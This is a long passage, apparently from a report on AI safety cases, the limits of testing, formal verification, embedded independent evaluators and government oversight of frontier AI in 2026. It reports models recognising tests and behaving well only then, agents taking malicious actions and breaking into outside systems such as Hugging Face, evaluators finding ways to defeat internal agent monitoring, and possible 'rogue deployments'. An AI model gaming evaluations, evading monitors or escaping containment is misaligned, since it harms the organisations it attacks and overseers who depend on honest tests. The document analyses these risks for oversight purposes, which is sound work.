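To turn the outline into a safety case, OpenAI would have to connect each practice to a claim. An automatic pause, for example, could support the claim that no agent does serious damage outside its test environment. The evidence would be the time the system takes to stop a staged escape, compared with the time an agent needs to reach an outside target.

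### What a clean test record can establish

Suppose the invented developer runs 30,000 independent tests and sees no serious failure. Dividing three by the number of tests again gives the upper bound on the model's failure rate at 95% confidence, which here is 0.01%.

At ten million tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.01% would mean 1,000 serious failures a day, and the tests haven't ruled that out. A single failure in the 30,000 tests would raise the bound to about 1,580 a day. Ruling out a rate of one failure a day would take 30 million tests without a failure, and ruling out a rate of one failure in ten years would take about 110 billion.

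The developer's customers generate 30 million tasks in three days, so real use can supply evidence on a scale that testing can't. METR (2026) gave weight to such evidence in reviewing Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6, and was more confident that the risk was very low because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. But failures in real use cause real harm, and a period without known incidents is evidence of safety only to the extent that someone would have noticed a failure.

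These figures also assume that the tests are a fair sample of the model's work. When they aren't, the bound can become almost worthless.

| What is wrong with the 30,000 clean tests | Highest failure rate not excluded | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| The model recognised 95% of them and behaved well because of that | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| They were 300 situations, each repeated 100 times with trivial changes | 1% | 100,000 |
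| 1% of real tasks are of a kind that the tests left out | About 1% | About 101,000 |
| The model recognised all of them and behaved well because of that | 100% | 10 million |

If the model recognised 95% of the 30,000 tests, only the other 1,500 are informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate becomes three divided by 1,500, or 0.2%. If the tests are near-identical repetitions of 300 situations, the developer has evidence about 300 situations, not 30,000. If the tests left out one kind of task, the model could fail at it every time without the developer finding out. Another million tests from the same collection would hardly help, because none of them would include that kind of task.

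The tests may be missing an ordinary accident. For example, Astra took malicious actions in 12% of the UK AI Security Institute's runs, when internet access seemed to have been left on. If 1% of the hypothetical developer's tasks involved a similar accident and its model behaved the same way, the model would take 12,000 malicious actions a day. Tests that didn't include such an accident would not reveal this behavior.

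An average failure rate is even less informative about misuse, because attackers search for a request that works and then repeat it. A claim about misuse has to be based on how much effort that search takes.

A single serious failure in testing can show that a claim in a safety case is false, but a clean record supports the claim only if the developer can also argue that the tests resemble the AI's actual work. If the tests establish only a weak upper bound on the failure rate, the developer can use other safeguards to reduce the remaining risk. For example, monitoring that stops 99% of serious failures would reduce 1,000 a day to ten, provided the monitor doesn't tend to miss the same cases that the tests missed.

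### What a guarantee could mean

People often ask for a guarantee that an AI system is safe. A statistical bound is a weak guarantee, since it allows some failures and depends on the sample. The strongest kind is a mathematical proof that a certain failure can't happen. In its outlines of possible safety cases, Anthropic called it "probably infeasible" to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world. It aimed for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

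*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result can be a limit on a probability instead of an absolute statement.

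The cap on data leaving a secure enclave is a simple example. The world model describes the circuit that counts outgoing bytes and how its state changes at each step. The specification is that no more than 3,200 bytes leave in any second. The verifier establishes that this holds for every possible sequence of inputs.

A proof of this kind avoids the sampling problem because it covers every possible input, including those nobody would have thought to test. If the circuit took a 64-bit number as input, there would be about 18 billion billion possible values, and testing ten million a day would take about five billion years. The proof also holds whether or not the model behind the circuit can recognise tests or tries to escape, because it doesn't depend on any assumption about what the model will do.

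#### Modelling the world

A proof is only as reliable as its world model, and critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough. Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs about symbols don't become proofs about physical reality, because the available models of biology and human behaviour are incomplete and nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail. Even the proof for the small byte counter fails if someone has altered the chip, or if data leaves as a radio signal that the world model doesn't include.

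Supporters of the approach reply that the world model needn't be complete. It can allow for a range of possibilities where people are uncertain, and it only has to be accurate enough for the task. The developer can also watch for signs that the world no longer matches the model, and switch to a simpler, safer system when that happens. Switching works well for a machine that can stop safely. It helps much less with an AI model that gives advice to strangers, because the developer can't observe most of what they do with the advice and can't take it back.

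#### Specifying harm

The other main objection is that nobody can write down everything that counts as harm. The cyber model shows how hard this is even in a technical field. A security company breaking into a customer's network to test it may use the same commands as a criminal breaking in to rob it. The difference is the customer's permission, which may exist only in a contract or a phone call. A specification that prohibited all break-ins would make the model useless for security testing, and one that allowed authorised break-ins would need a reliable way to tell who had authorised what.

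Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a developer can write a cautious specification without a complete theory of human values. The specification can prohibit a few clearly defined effects, even if this also blocks some harmless actions. This approach works well for a system with one job, such as balancing a power grid, where engineers already agree on limits for voltage and load. But the proof covers only the effects in the specification. A grid controller could stay within every limit and still cut off a hospital if the specification didn't require it to keep the hospital powered. A general-purpose model that performs ten million varied tasks a day would need a separate specification for nearly every kind of task.

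The proof is also difficult, because a large neural network is far harder to analyse than a byte counter. One option is to leave the network unverified and prove properties of its output, such as a program or a plan for the grid. The network can then remain opaque, because a plan without a valid proof never takes effect. Supporters also expect AI to do much of the work of writing models and proofs. People would still have to judge whether the world model describes the world correctly and whether the specification prohibits the right things.

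#### The state of the work in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the use of formal proof with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme. Frontier developers' published safety arguments still depend on other kinds of evidence. Anthropic's eight claims rest on tests, past experience and monitoring, and OpenAI regards even aviation's standard of argument as something to work towards. Formal proof comes closest to frontier models in the equipment around them, such as the verified protocols in RAND's proposed data centres.

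The invented developer can use proofs in the same limited way. It could prove that its output cap holds, that no software path lets a person acting alone copy the weights, and that agents can't alter the logs of their own actions. Each proof would replace a claim about how the model tends to behave with a narrower claim about a small piece of equipment, which inspectors could examine for tampering.

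## Letting independent evaluators check the claims

An inspector could check the hypothetical developer's byte counter directly, but most of the developer's other claims rest on records that only its own staff can see. Customers, rivals and the public need assurance, meaning grounds for relying on those claims, and usually have to get it from an independent evaluator who examines the records for them.

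### What an outsider needs to see

The right evidence depends on the claim. The table uses five claims that the invented developer might make.

| Claim | What an evaluator needs | What the developer's summary could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Only 20 people can copy the weights | Server settings, access logs, staff interviews, an attack exercise | A shared emergency password |
| The filters see all customer traffic | A map of every route to the model; marked test requests sent along each | A platform where someone switched the filters off |
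| The model rarely attacks outside systems | The unreleased model; records of its internal use | Incidents that the staff classed as test errors |
| Training did not reward cheating | Training data, graders and training code | Graders that nobody reviewed |
| The model passed its alignment tests | Every result, including failures and abandoned tests | Nine failed attempts before the pass |

An evaluator needs several kinds of evidence to check who can copy the weights. Server settings show who has permission today, but an administrator can change them just before the evaluator arrives. Logs show who used that permission over the past year, provided nobody could edit them. Staff may know about exceptions that appear in neither the settings nor the logs. An attack exercise tests whether someone without permission can take a copy.

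An evaluator who can test only released models learns little about the alignment of models the company already uses internally. METR, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), says that people evaluating unreleased models should ideally have the same access to infrastructure and code, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

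### From a summary to continuous access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal from the research institute AVERI, sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the highest, AAL-4, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. A company's summary of itself doesn't qualify for any level, because nobody outside the company has checked it.

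In October 2025, METR published a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report from that year, an early step beyond a summary. Much of Anthropic's evidence was already public, including capability tests, alignment audits and the observed behaviour of released models. METR also saw some material that the public didn't, and judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. It could check part of the capability evidence against its own earlier measurements of several Claude models. METR agreed that the risk was very low but questioned parts of the reasoning. It also acknowledged that its methods wouldn't have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

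A review of documents can still embarrass the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report that rated the danger from automated research as very low, and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR needed extra documents to reach this finding, but no new experiments. Reviewing documents can show an evaluator that the evidence is too weak for a conclusion, but not that the evidence is false.

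Evaluators can find out more by attacking a system themselves. METR sent a staff member to Anthropic for three weeks in early 2026 to try to defeat part of the company's monitoring of its internal agents, and the staff member found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. The two researchers also found several weaknesses, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them that it had repaired everything affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs, so the public has to rely on the company's word.

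These exercises each covered one company, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in its earlier work. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents operate without permission, but couldn't have made them hard to shut down. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months, so the finding may offer little reassurance by late 2026. The main argument for letting evaluators stay is that a one-off assessment becomes outdated quickly when models change this fast.

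### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's members are embedded evaluators, meaning independent assessors whose access to a developer's models, records and staff is close to an employee's.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can report on the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto their findings. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covered. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, adds that Anthropic encourages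 its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on alignment.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Architecture may be the most important of these, because an evaluator judging whether a Claude model can do as much unwritten reasoning as GPT-6 Astra would want to know how Anthropic built the Claude model.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture,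 and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

METR published reviews of two sections of the August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. The first appeared only five days after the announcement, so METR probably made little use of the new access in writing it. A better test of that access will be whether METR finds something that Anthropic's staff missed or preferred not to mention.

### OpenAI's four agreements

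Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations and linked these agreements to its promises under the White House Accord. The table draws on thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

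| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, partly trained versions, training data, flagged behaviour | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Partly trained versions, records of training and tests, monitoring records | One run; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet agreed |
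| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment tests after training | Selected models, the tests, their results, safety case documents | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | OpenAI's models and systems, through Goodfire's own tools | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

METR can set its own priorities within its one training run and decide how to test the model. Apollo has the unusually precise task of testing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt. Each claim could turn out to be false, which makes the assessment more useful than a general opinion about whether OpenAI takes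 safety seriously.

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

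OpenAI's right to choose whom Apollo interviews may be a bigger limitation than any of these rules. Suppose 200 employees work on a system and five of them know about a serious problem. An evaluator who interviews 20 employees at random has a 41% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company chooses the 20, the chance could be zero, and the evaluator couldn't tell.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that these terms fall well short of independence and of Altman's promise. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said much the same. thezvi agrees that the evaluators have nothing like an employee's access, because they can't see Slack, where much of the company's internal discussion presumably takes place. More importantly, none of the four evaluators checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, whereas METR's mandate at Anthropic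 includes the company's practices.

OpenAI calls this a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI intends to arrange further embedded work, and Transluce plans a broader eight-week assessment in early 2027, covering how test results affect release decisions. The current investigations of particular questions are useful, and OpenAI chose capable people to carry them out, but the agreements don't fulfil the promise of employee-like access. If Apollo started in mid-November, its four months will end in March 2027, so its findings can't yet settle how well the arrangement works.

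### The evaluator as a way in for thieves

Every evaluator with deep access gives thieves another target. Suppose each organisation that holds a developer's secrets has a 2% chance per year of a break-in that reaches those secrets. If there are four such evaluators and the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 7.8%, on top of the risk at the developer itself.

In February, METR (2026) described how it protects confidential information. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and everyone refers to it by an animal codename, even in private conversation. Outside specialists advise METR on security, and it has its systems tested or audited at least once a year.

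A month later, a thief got into a researcher's personal cloud server, where a fault had disabled the login check, and found a key to METR's account for public models. METR (2026) reports that the thief used the key for three weeks and spent about $600,000 of credits. METR didn't notice the spending, partly because its own evaluations use so much computing. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models began probing METR's systems and trying to deceive its staff. An independent security researcher told METR that it had accidentally left open a way to reach a database containing some output from sensitive models. METR found no evidence that the hackers had discovered this flaw.

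METR responded by separating its public services from its internal systems, hiring a head of security and restricting what researchers can run on their own machines. These are sensible fixes, but a nonprofit can hardly match the security of a developer that is trying to keep out state attackers.

It is safer to keep the secrets with the developer. At OpenAI last summer, the METR and Redwood researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. Under this arrangement, a thief who broke into METR's network would find much less. The evaluators do become potential insiders at the developer, so the developer should vet, monitor and restrict them as it does its own employees. Evaluators rarely need to read the weights, so they can use the same restricted interfaces as the staff.

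Developers also worry that evaluators will carry ideas to competitors, which is harder to prevent when the same organisation works with several developers. METR's internal barriers help, since the people evaluating one company's model can't see the records for another company's model. A waiting period before an embedded evaluator may take a job at a rival would also help.

### Publishing findings without helping attackers

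A public report that explains exactly how to avoid a developer's monitoring would help a thief, or a model that read it, but one that says only "we found some weaknesses" gives the public little to judge. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on their summer exercise and published a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material, and the researchers had agreed not to disclose where it had done so. That agreement made the summary much less informative, because readers couldn't tell whether an omission was minor or important.

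The later agreements are better in this respect because METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI can tell readers that something is missing and discuss how much it matters. An evaluator can also delay publishing the technical details until the developer has fixed the problem, as security researchers often do with software flaws. The delay should have a fixed end date, and the evaluator should check the repair before reporting it as complete. Until then, the evaluator can still publish how serious the weakness was, how long it had existed and whether the developer's staff already knew about it.

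### Who pays and who can end the access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Financial independence is achievable. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so it doesn't need fees from any one developer, although developers give it free use of their models. The $600,000 of stolen credits had been a gift of this kind. Payment is the least documented part of OpenAI's four agreements. A developer's interest in buying an evaluator can also complicate their relationship. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

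Operational independence is much harder, because nobody can study an unreleased model without its developer's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can presumably choose others next time. An evaluator who expects to need access again next year has a reason to be gentle this year, even if unpaid. METR's critical review in May is some evidence against this worry, since Anthropic gave METR far more access five months later. But we can't infer from one case how a company would react to a finding that delayed an important release.

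One remedy would be for developers to pay into a common fund and for an independent board to choose and pay the evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* also considers alternatives to having the audited company pay. Another remedy would be a contract that commits the developer to a fixed term, requires it to give notice before ending access, and lets the evaluator publish that access has ended and the reasons given. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

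Private interviews will reveal little if employees are afraid to speak. According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly dismissed the three safety researchers for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the researchers' former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. A developer could counter this by stating in writing what staff may discuss and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

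### Too few people

Evaluators of frontier models need to understand how the models work and how tests can go wrong, and few people outside the developers have that experience. METR took part in almost every case described so far. If it overlooks a type of problem, it could wrongly give both Anthropic and OpenAI a clean report.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, while METR has six people who must both read a company's internal records and design their own tests. He would treat the result as a pilot and see whether the number of evaluators grows with the models' capability.

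Six people who each read 200 records per working day would need about 30 years to read the 9.2 million records that Claude reviewed in Anthropic's search for cyber incidents.

Evaluators therefore have to use AI too. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, spending six days on site in total. Mother Jones reports that they had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the output of these AI agents was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Evaluators can measure this problem by planting known incidents in the records. It would also be wise not to rely only on a model made by the company under investigation, although using a rival's model would mean sending the company's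 secrets to that rival.

More evaluators will be needed. Anthropic's tiers offer one way to develop them, because an organisation can start with a narrow question and earn wider access, as Anthropic says SecureBio might. Conventional security companies could check server settings and run attack exercises, so that the few alignment specialists can focus on work that only they can do.

### Assurance for rivals and business customers

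In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test designed to provoke invented answers.

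A rival has the necessary expertise and little reason to be lenient, but it may exaggerate a competitor's faults, or go easy on them in the hope of the same treatment. The exchange covered only models that were already public, so neither company could learn from it how the other's unreleased models behaved or whether a state could steal their weights.

Rivals have good reason to want that information, since the value of their own security depends partly on everyone else's. But no company will show a competitor its server settings. A shared evaluator could keep those details private and answer a narrower question, such as whether, in the past six months, each developer had stopped an attack by testers with an employee's credentials. If one developer refused to take part, the others would learn something from that too.

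An assessment of a developer's internal risks may not cover what business customers need to know. A bank that lets an agent use its payment system, for example, needs to know whether the agent will exceed its instructions when it has the bank's tools and permissions. METR can't see customer data at Anthropic, so its reports will contain little about how well the company protects customers' files. General security certificates cover data protection more fully, but not how a model behaves.

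Before relying on an evaluator's report, a customer should check which model version it covers, who chose the evidence, and what the evaluator asked for and didn't get. A large customer can also ask to read a fuller version under a confidentiality agreement. Its contract with the developer could require the developer to notify it when a claim in the report stops being true, for instance because the model has changed or the evaluator has lost access.

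### A standards body run by the industry

Reports are hard to compare when each developer negotiates its own terms. In September 2026, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a common body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes SAFA as modelled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

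According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same report, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define what developers must do to honour their voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. Its planners were still debating whether it should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some people in the working group thought it lacked the resources.

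Certified auditors and common definitions would address several of the problems above. A developer could no longer count six weeks of narrow access as an audit if the standard required more, and evaluators wouldn't have to negotiate the right to publish each time.

Critics fear that SAFA would entrench its founders. The three companies would help decide what counts as a frontier model, what its developer must do and who may check it. Even without bad intent, they could write rules that suit companies selling access through their own servers. For example, a rule requiring developers to monitor all use of a model would exclude open-weight developers, who can't see how people use downloaded copies. The Chinese account also quotes a skeptic who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, and observed that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk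 by founding new organisations.

The reply is that the standards would apply only to developers whose models reached a capability threshold. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, and a small company with a weaker model would face no new costs. This addresses the burden on small companies but not the founders' control over the rules, because a developer that reached the threshold in 2028 would have to meet standards that its established competitors had written.

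The comparison with FINRA suggests a remedy, since FINRA's rules need approval from a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that SAFA would operate independently of government control, although Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had originally proposed a body with US backing. Without government approval of its rules, SAFA could at least give open-weight developers and customers seats on its board, publish the reasons for each threshold, and let an outside panel hear appeals. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. His approach would avoid entrenchment, but outsiders would have to rely on each company's word.

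SAFA might also have its own conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was reportedly among the candidates for scientific adviser, though some candidates hadn't been approached. If she advised the body that certifies auditors while still running METR, she would have influence over the standards for her own organisation and its competitors. She could avoid this by taking no part in certification decisions.

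As of the late September reports, SAFA was still a plan. The companies hoped to launch it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but they hadn't settled its leadership, membership or division of work with the government's testing centre.

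## Giving governments grounds for trust

An embedded evaluator sees what the developer agrees to show, but a government can make disclosure a legal duty and punish a company that refuses. If a developer has to publish its safety plan, the government learns what the developer claims. An audit requirement means that someone else checks whether those claims are true. A permission requirement prevents the developer from releasing or using a model until an official agrees. Most laws on frontier AI require publication, and a few also require audits. No EU or US law makes permission a routine condition of release.

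### What each regime lets a government do

| Regime | What the government learns | What it can check | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer's safety framework, a report on each model, serious incidents | The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself | The Commission can restrict or recall a model and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
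| California's SB 53 | A published framework, a report at release, safety incidents, summaries of risk from internal use | Little directly, as the law requires no audit; it protects whistleblowers | Nothing in advance; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California, with incident reports within 72 hours | No routine audit; a state office oversees developers | Nothing in advance; fines |
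| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same as California | Independent audits every year from 2028 | No approval step before release |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | The abilities of models that developers submit voluntarily, up to 30 days before release | Government staff test the models themselves | Nothing, according to the order |

The EU's rules are the broadest. They cover the most capable general-purpose models, and the AI Act presumes that a model falls in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules in August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice.

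A developer that signs the Code must set a security goal that names the attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outside groups. Companies' published thresholds usually lack this information. A goal that left out every employee able to request access to the weights, as Anthropic's 2025 standard did, would be hard to reconcile with the Code. But the Code doesn't tie the goal to one of RAND's security levels, so two developers could name the same attackers and prepare for very different amounts of effort from them.

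The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups the three state laws as transparency measures, all of which Anthropic supported. These laws are weak because a company can write one document for the regulator and run itself by another. OpenAI (2026) says its Frontier Governance Framework applies parts of its internal approach to specific legal obligations, and that its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that a company could satisfy a reporting law without revealing much. California can punish a developer for breaking the plan it published, but not for abandoning a stricter plan it kept out of the legal document.

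Illinois's audits should reduce this problem, because an auditor can compare the published plan with what the staff do. But the audits won't begin until 2028, and a company can pass a compliance audit by following a weak plan.

The June order gives the federal government early access to the model instead of a document about it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). Eight days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it to go further. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

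### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Within weeks, the order looked much less voluntary. In June 2026 the White House told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that the suspension lasted nearly three weeks. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies.

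Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written during the suspension by a former White House staff member who had worked on the administration's AI strategy, accepts that the government's security concerns were legitimate. But it objects that the order had in practice created a licensing system, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. The government had few people who could write such requirements. Senior officials had dismissed the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within days of his appointment, and the center's staff had reportedly been under an order to stop work for much of the period.

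Without published criteria, Anthropic couldn't have prepared for the decision, and it had no list of repairs that would end the suspension. The public couldn't tell whether officials had found a specific danger or were being cautious about a model they didn't understand. A delay is also expensive, because a developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a three-week suspension uses up about a sixth of it.

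The essay predicted that the government would refuse every request for a general release until a standard existed. This was too pessimistic, since the government soon lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. But a developer planning its next model can't learn much from either decision if it doesn't know why officials made it. And if officials had found a serious flaw, other developers would have had no way to check their own models for it.

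### Secret tests

The June order gave officials until 1 August to finish a framework for testing models. They met the deadline, but the White House didn't publish the framework. Fortune's *‘Baffling’* (2026) reports that officials instead reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others.

There are good reasons to keep some of the testing secret. Developers could train their models on published tests, deliberately or not, and the scores would then mean little. Details of how a model breaks into a network would also help attackers. Semafor adds that early access gives the US government a head start on new cyber capabilities, for attack as well as defence, which it would want to keep private.

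Critics reply that regulators don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars. Passing an unpublished test gives the public little reason for confidence, because outsiders can't judge whether a dangerous model would have failed it. Secrecy also causes trouble for developers. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that companies the government hasn't briefed would have to decide whether to take part without knowing what that involves.

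Semafor's commentator thinks critics shouldn't assume the government is hiding much, because the science of testing AI is still immature. If so, the case for secrecy is weaker, since publishing an immature framework would give away little.

Most of the disagreement goes away if the government publishes the rules but keeps the test questions secret. For the invented developer's cyber model, officials could announce that they will test it on 20 simulated company networks, and that a model able to take over more than five of them unaided needs stronger safeguards before general release. They could also publish who decides, how long the decision may take and how to appeal. The 20 networks would stay secret, and officials would replace them regularly, so that a developer could prepare for the rule but not train its model on the test.

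### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to make sure the models don't hack other systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

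These arrangements are sensible, and the second and third lines of checking resemble those in other industries. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". It has no legal force and sets no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments.

Even a court with the power to enforce the Accord would struggle to find a breach, because the companies promise "robust" controls without saying what those controls must achieve. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, so a company can choose an auditor, ask it a narrow question and say the promise has been kept. The reports go to the company's board, and the Accord gives the government no right to see them.

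The text acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei welcomed the Accord but also wants legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

A public promise may still have some legal force. If a company announces that it has working controls when it knows it doesn't, a state could accuse it of misleading its customers. California made this kind of accusation about OpenAI's statements seven weeks later.

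### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The case tests whether a state that did not require an audit or a licence beforehand can still hold a developer liable after an accident, under laws that apply to any business.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the two claims. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents into other people's systems without permission. He also argues that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people, and that the potential harm outweighed the social value of testing this way. The complaint covers more than Hugging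 Face, alleging, for instance, that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman objected that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack. The objection is partly fair, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI took reasonable care. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), Bonta's office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws.

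The financial threat depends on how a court counts violations, since California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each one. If the court counted 80 incidents against the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted one million customers who had each seen a misleading statement, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants the court to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and order OpenAI to change how it works. Such an order could do more for safety than the fines, but a judge would have to decide what counts as adequate containment for an AI agent.

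AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's statement that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". The figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These weren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI's own count has become evidence against it, so other developers may now look less hard for such incidents or describe them more narrowly. A law that requires reporting and punishes concealment more heavily than the incident itself would reduce this problem with relying on liability.

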